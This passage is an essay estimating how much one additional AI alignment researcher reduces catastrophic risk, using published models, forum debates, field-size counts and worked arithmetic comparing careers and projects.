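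Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions.

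If they are right, the low risk in July 2026 is weak evidence that alignment research has reduced the danger Christiano was estimating, because he was concerned with AI powerful enough to damage the whole future. Limited capabilities also protect people only until models become more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

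## What one more researcher contributes

Even if a thousand people could halve the risk, someone deciding whether to join them needs to know how much difference one more person would make. Christiano told AI Impacts that a marginal person could "easily" supply a thousandth of the reduction, but that figure is the average effect, which is the reduction divided equally among a thousand people. The marginal effect is how much of the reduction would be lost if one of them stayed away, and it can be very different from the average.

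Five percentage points of the future's value, divided across the programme's 20,000 person-years, is 1 in 400,000 of that value per person-year. If every year counts the same, someone who works on alignment for three years and then leaves contributes about 1 in 130,000, rather than 1 in 20,000.

### Diminishing returns

The first people in a field can choose the most promising problems, so later arrivals usually add less. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk falls from 10% to 5% as the field grows from 50 people to 1,000, and that each doubling of the field reduces the risk by the same number of percentage points. Growing from 50 to 1,000 takes about 4.3 doublings, so each reduces the risk by about 1.16 points. When N people are working, one more reduces it by roughly 5 ÷ (N × ln 20) points, or 1.67 ÷ N.

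| People working for the whole period | What the next person adds |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 330 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 60,000 |

The average contribution of the 950 people who join is about 1 in 19,000. The first person contributes six times that average, and the last contributes a third of it.

Which row applies to someone depends on how big the field will eventually get without them, not on how big it is when they join. If a thousand people are going to work on alignment anyway, a person who joins as number 51 raises the eventual total to 1,001, which is worth about 1 in 60,000. The top row applies to someone who expects the field to stay tiny. People who join early could still matter more than this if they recruit others or start work nobody else would have.

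Christiano seems to have meant the thousandth as a cautious figure for a small field, since he used the word "easily" and said that few people worked on the problem. He didn't say how much he expected the field to grow.

### Two models of an AI safety career

In 2022 Jordan Taylor, a PhD student considering a move into AI safety, posted a model of the value of such a career on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its table had a column for each set of opinions about how soon advanced AI would arrive, how many people would work on safety, how useful their work would be and how long humanity would otherwise survive. Taylor's own guess was a 20% chance that within 20 years AI would be able to do most economically useful work better than a very effective person. Taylor found that the career looked extremely valuable unless someone confidently held several pessimistic or dismissive beliefs at once.

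For the columns where safety work plausibly mattered, Taylor gave the whole field a 10% chance of averting disaster if AI would otherwise be misaligned, and divided this by the expected number of researchers. A commenter pointed out that this gives the average effect of a researcher, when the model should use the marginal effect. A field of 500 people surely has more than half as much chance of averting disaster as a field of 1,000, so the second 500 add less than the first. The commenter preferred to assume that each doubling of all the work done so far cuts the risk by perhaps 5% to 10%, and thought the results might be only a bit smaller than Taylor's.

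Taylor agreed and added a correction to the spreadsheet. In the new rows, the value of each extra researcher declines exponentially, and the user sets the rate by entering how much a field half the size would achieve. If it would achieve three quarters as much, the next person adds about 27% of the average researcher's contribution, compared with about 65% if it would achieve 60% as much. Using the 27% figure, Christiano's 1 in 20,000 becomes about 1 in 73,000, which is close to the bottom row of the table above.

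Another commenter doubted that anyone could know the shape of this curve. One brilliant researcher might have no chance of solving alignment alone, while an organisation built around the same ideas might succeed. In that case, later researchers would contribute more than the first, at least for a while, and correcting for diminishing returns would make the estimate less accurate.

The commenter's percentages also provide a rough check on Christiano's estimates. Suppose the field had done 300 person-years of work by 2019, a figure invented for illustration. Adding 20,000 more would double the total about six times, and each doubling would have to cut the risk by about 11% to halve it overall, which is slightly above the commenter's range. At 5% per doubling, the same work would lower the risk from 10% to only about 7.3%.

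Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, adopted the 5% for a more sceptical model. Hazem was a first-year university student choosing between AI safety research and starting a company in order to donate the profits. In the model, a new graduate has 3.6 working years before human-level AI arrives. Hazem counts these as 1.7 years because junior researchers produce less than average, then keeps 30% of the result because someone equally good might have taken the job. Hazem estimates that the career does as much good as donating $13.6 million to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives.

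At Hazem's price of $4,000 per life, $13.6 million saves 3,400 lives. In the model, about 90 billion present and future lives are at stake, so the researcher's contribution is about 1 in 26 million. At Christiano's rate, 3.6 years of work would contribute about 1 in 110,000, some 240 times as much. Hazem's 0.75% risk of catastrophe accounts for a factor of 13 in this gap, the lower productivity of juniors for about two, and the 30% for more than three. That leaves a factor of only about two and a half for the effect of research itself.

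The 0.75% was also a mistake. Hazem had attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but one of its members pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. Using 25% raises the contribution to about 1 in 800,000. Hazem posted a correction without changing the article, warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses the article only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

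### Whether researchers add up

Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, nearly every newcomer with the vision to lead research pursues a new direction. He saw no synergy between Christiano's research and that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and he thought adding a third leading researcher, John Wentworth, didn't really speed up either of them. He thought assistants and support staff might double a leader's speed, but not much more.

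Soares illustrated this with what he called a crappy toy model, in which every leader's approach would eventually work, but only after 30 years of study. However many leaders join, nobody finds a solution until 30 years after the first one started. He accepted that real approaches take different amounts of time, so more people would help somewhat, though not in proportion to their number.

One reply is that Christiano was estimating a reduction in risk, and separate approaches can reduce risk without speeding each other up. If each has an independent 2% chance of working, there is an 18% chance that at least one of ten works, and an eleventh adds another 1.6 percentage points. But an approach has to work before dangerous AI arrives. If every approach takes 30 years and that AI arrives in 20, a thousand people achieve no more than one person. Soares's objection is therefore strongest against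 hopes for a complete theory, and weaker against work that people can divide up, such as testing models for many kinds of failure.

Productivity is also very uneven. Price's law, which comes up in the discussion of *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), is a rule of thumb that half the contributions in a field come from the square root of the number of people in it. In a field of 1,000, about 32 people would do half the work. If they also produced half of Christiano's five points, each of them would contribute about 1 in 1,300 and each of the other 968 about 1 in 39,000, compared with an average of 1 in 20,000.

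Taylor replied that people who haven't entered the field don't know where they will end up, so they should think of themselves as a random draw from it and expect to contribute the average amount, even though most of them will do less. That is fair for someone who knows nothing about their own prospects, but few people are in that position. A commenter pointed out that someone who has published research and can get into a top PhD programme should expect to do better than someone without that record. Taylor then changed the post to say that people might get strong indications of how well they will do before they enter the field.

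Taking a job in the field also doesn't necessarily add a researcher to it. If two equally good people apply for one position, the field ends up the same size whichever gets it. Hazem's 30% is a guess meant to allow for this. It is based on evidence that applications to MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, were growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of people doing research grew only 1.25-fold. This could mean that jobs and supervisors are scarce, in which case one more applicant changes little, or that few applicants are good enough, in which case a strong one changes a lot. Taylor thought replaceability mattered less in alignment than in most fields because the whole field had room to grow. The person who doesn't get the job may also do something else useful.

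A more serious worry is that the work could do harm. Yudkowsky, commenting on Hazem's article, wrote that the hard part is making the effect positive at all. Worthless research takes attention away from better work, and researchers who exaggerate their progress encourage false hope. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, believed that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. He advised people not to enter the field unless they could explain why earlier work had done harm and how they would avoid repeating it. Christiano's own work on learning from human feedback is an obvious case to consider, since it made chatbots much more useful as products.

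Hazem suggested modelling this as a 90% chance that each doubling of effort lowers the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected cut is then 8% per doubling, so the possibility of harm reduces the expected benefit by only a fifth. If the odds were 60 to 40, the expected cut would be 2%, and at even odds it would be zero. Christiano's five points are for a programme that goes well, so they don't include much of this danger. Someone unsure whether a particular project helps should discount its value much more than someone unsure only how much it helps.

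### How many people work on the problem

The field was tiny when Christiano gave the interview. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* collects earlier estimates of about 30 technical researchers in 2017, 50 in 2020 and fewer than 100 in 2021. Its own count for 2022 was 300, plus 100 people in areas such as policy. Part of that increase comes from counting more generously, since the same source that gives 30 for 2017 gives only about 100 for 2022.

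For 2025, Hazem cites a count of about 600 people in technical AI safety work and 500 in other AI safety work. The count covers only organisations known for AI safety, so it leaves out some academics and others who work on the same problems elsewhere. In *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. Those challenges include misuse and extreme concentrations of power, which Christiano left out of his 10%.

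The field has already reached about the thousand people Christiano imagined, although they haven't yet worked for 20 years. On the illustrative curve, the next person would lower the risk by about 1 in 36,000 if there are 600 others and by 1 in 180,000 if there are 3,000. The curve assumes that the risk started at 10%. If it started at 20% and the same work would still halve it, each person would lower it by twice as much. Someone who agrees with Christiano's more recent, higher estimates of the risk could therefore think that a new researcher contributes about as much as he said in 2019, even though the field is about 20 times larger.

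A shorter deadline leaves time for far fewer person-years of work, so each one is a larger share of the total, but the total will probably achieve less.

If AI systems do alignment research, an extra person could matter much less than before or about as much. Suppose AI supplies as much labour as 9,000 researchers, alongside 1,000 people. If a newcomer adds only one researcher's worth of labour to the total of 10,000, the illustrative curve gives a contribution of 1 in 600,000. But if AI labour is useful only when people direct and check it, and each person can handle nine AI workers, a newcomer adds ten researchers' worth and the contribution is 1 in 60,000 again. The figure of 9,000 may be far too low, since 80,000 Hours thinks it may be possible to run from thousands to hundreds of millions of copies of an AI that can replace a human engineer. With that much AI labour, the most valuable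 people would probably be those who can find ways to check more of it.

### Comparing careers and research projects

Christiano's calculation is easy to redo with other inputs.

| | Risk | Proportion removed | One person's share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 10% | 1/10,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Christiano | 10% | 50% | 1/1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| High | 30% | 60% | 1/300 | 1 in 1,700 |

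The low and high results differ by a factor of 1,200. The risk and the proportion removed each account for a factor of six, and one person's share accounts for 33. In this range, the share matters nearly as much as the other two inputs combined, though people argue mostly about the risk. Individuals can also judge their own share better than the other two inputs, because it depends on their skills, the job they would take and who would do it otherwise.

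A contribution of 1 in 20,000 doesn't by itself show that someone should work on alignment, because another career might contribute more. One commenter made this point about Taylor's model, and Taylor agreed that it hadn't compared alignment with careers in, say, biosecurity or policy. To compare them, a person has to express both in the same unit and use the marginal effect for both. Suppose that pandemics threaten 2% of the future's value, that more work could remove a quarter of this, and that one more person would supply a 500th of the reduction. That comes to 1 in 100,000, against 1 in 60,000 for alignment at the end of the illustrative curve. Someone who would be twice as productive as average in biosecurity and half as productive in alignment should expect to contribute 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 120,000 respectively. Their personal fit reverses the order, even though the risk from AI is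 five times larger in this example. (All the pandemic figures are invented.)

Hazem compared safety research with donating to GiveWell's charities, partly to persuade people who care about global health but doubt the risk from AI. Several commenters replied that someone who accepts the risk could donate to safety research instead. For that person, the alternative to doing the research is paying someone else to do it, which would cost far less than the $5.1 million a year Hazem calculated.

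tlevin (2022), in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, advised people to choose the most important problem unless they had good reason to think that differences in personal fit outweighed differences in importance. Less than a year later, tlevin withdrew the conclusion and recommended AI governance to most people starting out, except those with outstanding talent for alignment research or a very strong fit for something else. The method hadn't changed much. Governance now looked more tractable than tlevin had thought, and alignment research less so.

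*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* accepts that the work may be good but argues that nobody knows how effective it is. It recommends that people early in their careers hedge across different worldviews, for example by earning money to donate. Hedging makes most sense for someone whose estimates for several careers overlap, and less for someone with an unusual talent for one of them, who would give up a lot by switching.

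The same arithmetic can help researchers choose between projects. Suppose a project addresses a fifth of a 10% risk and has a 1% chance of cutting that part in half. The expected reduction in total risk is 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 10,000. If the project would take ten people two years, the reduction is 1 in 200,000 per person-year, twice Christiano's average. If another team would probably do the same work a year later, the project loses most of its value, unless having the results a year earlier matters.
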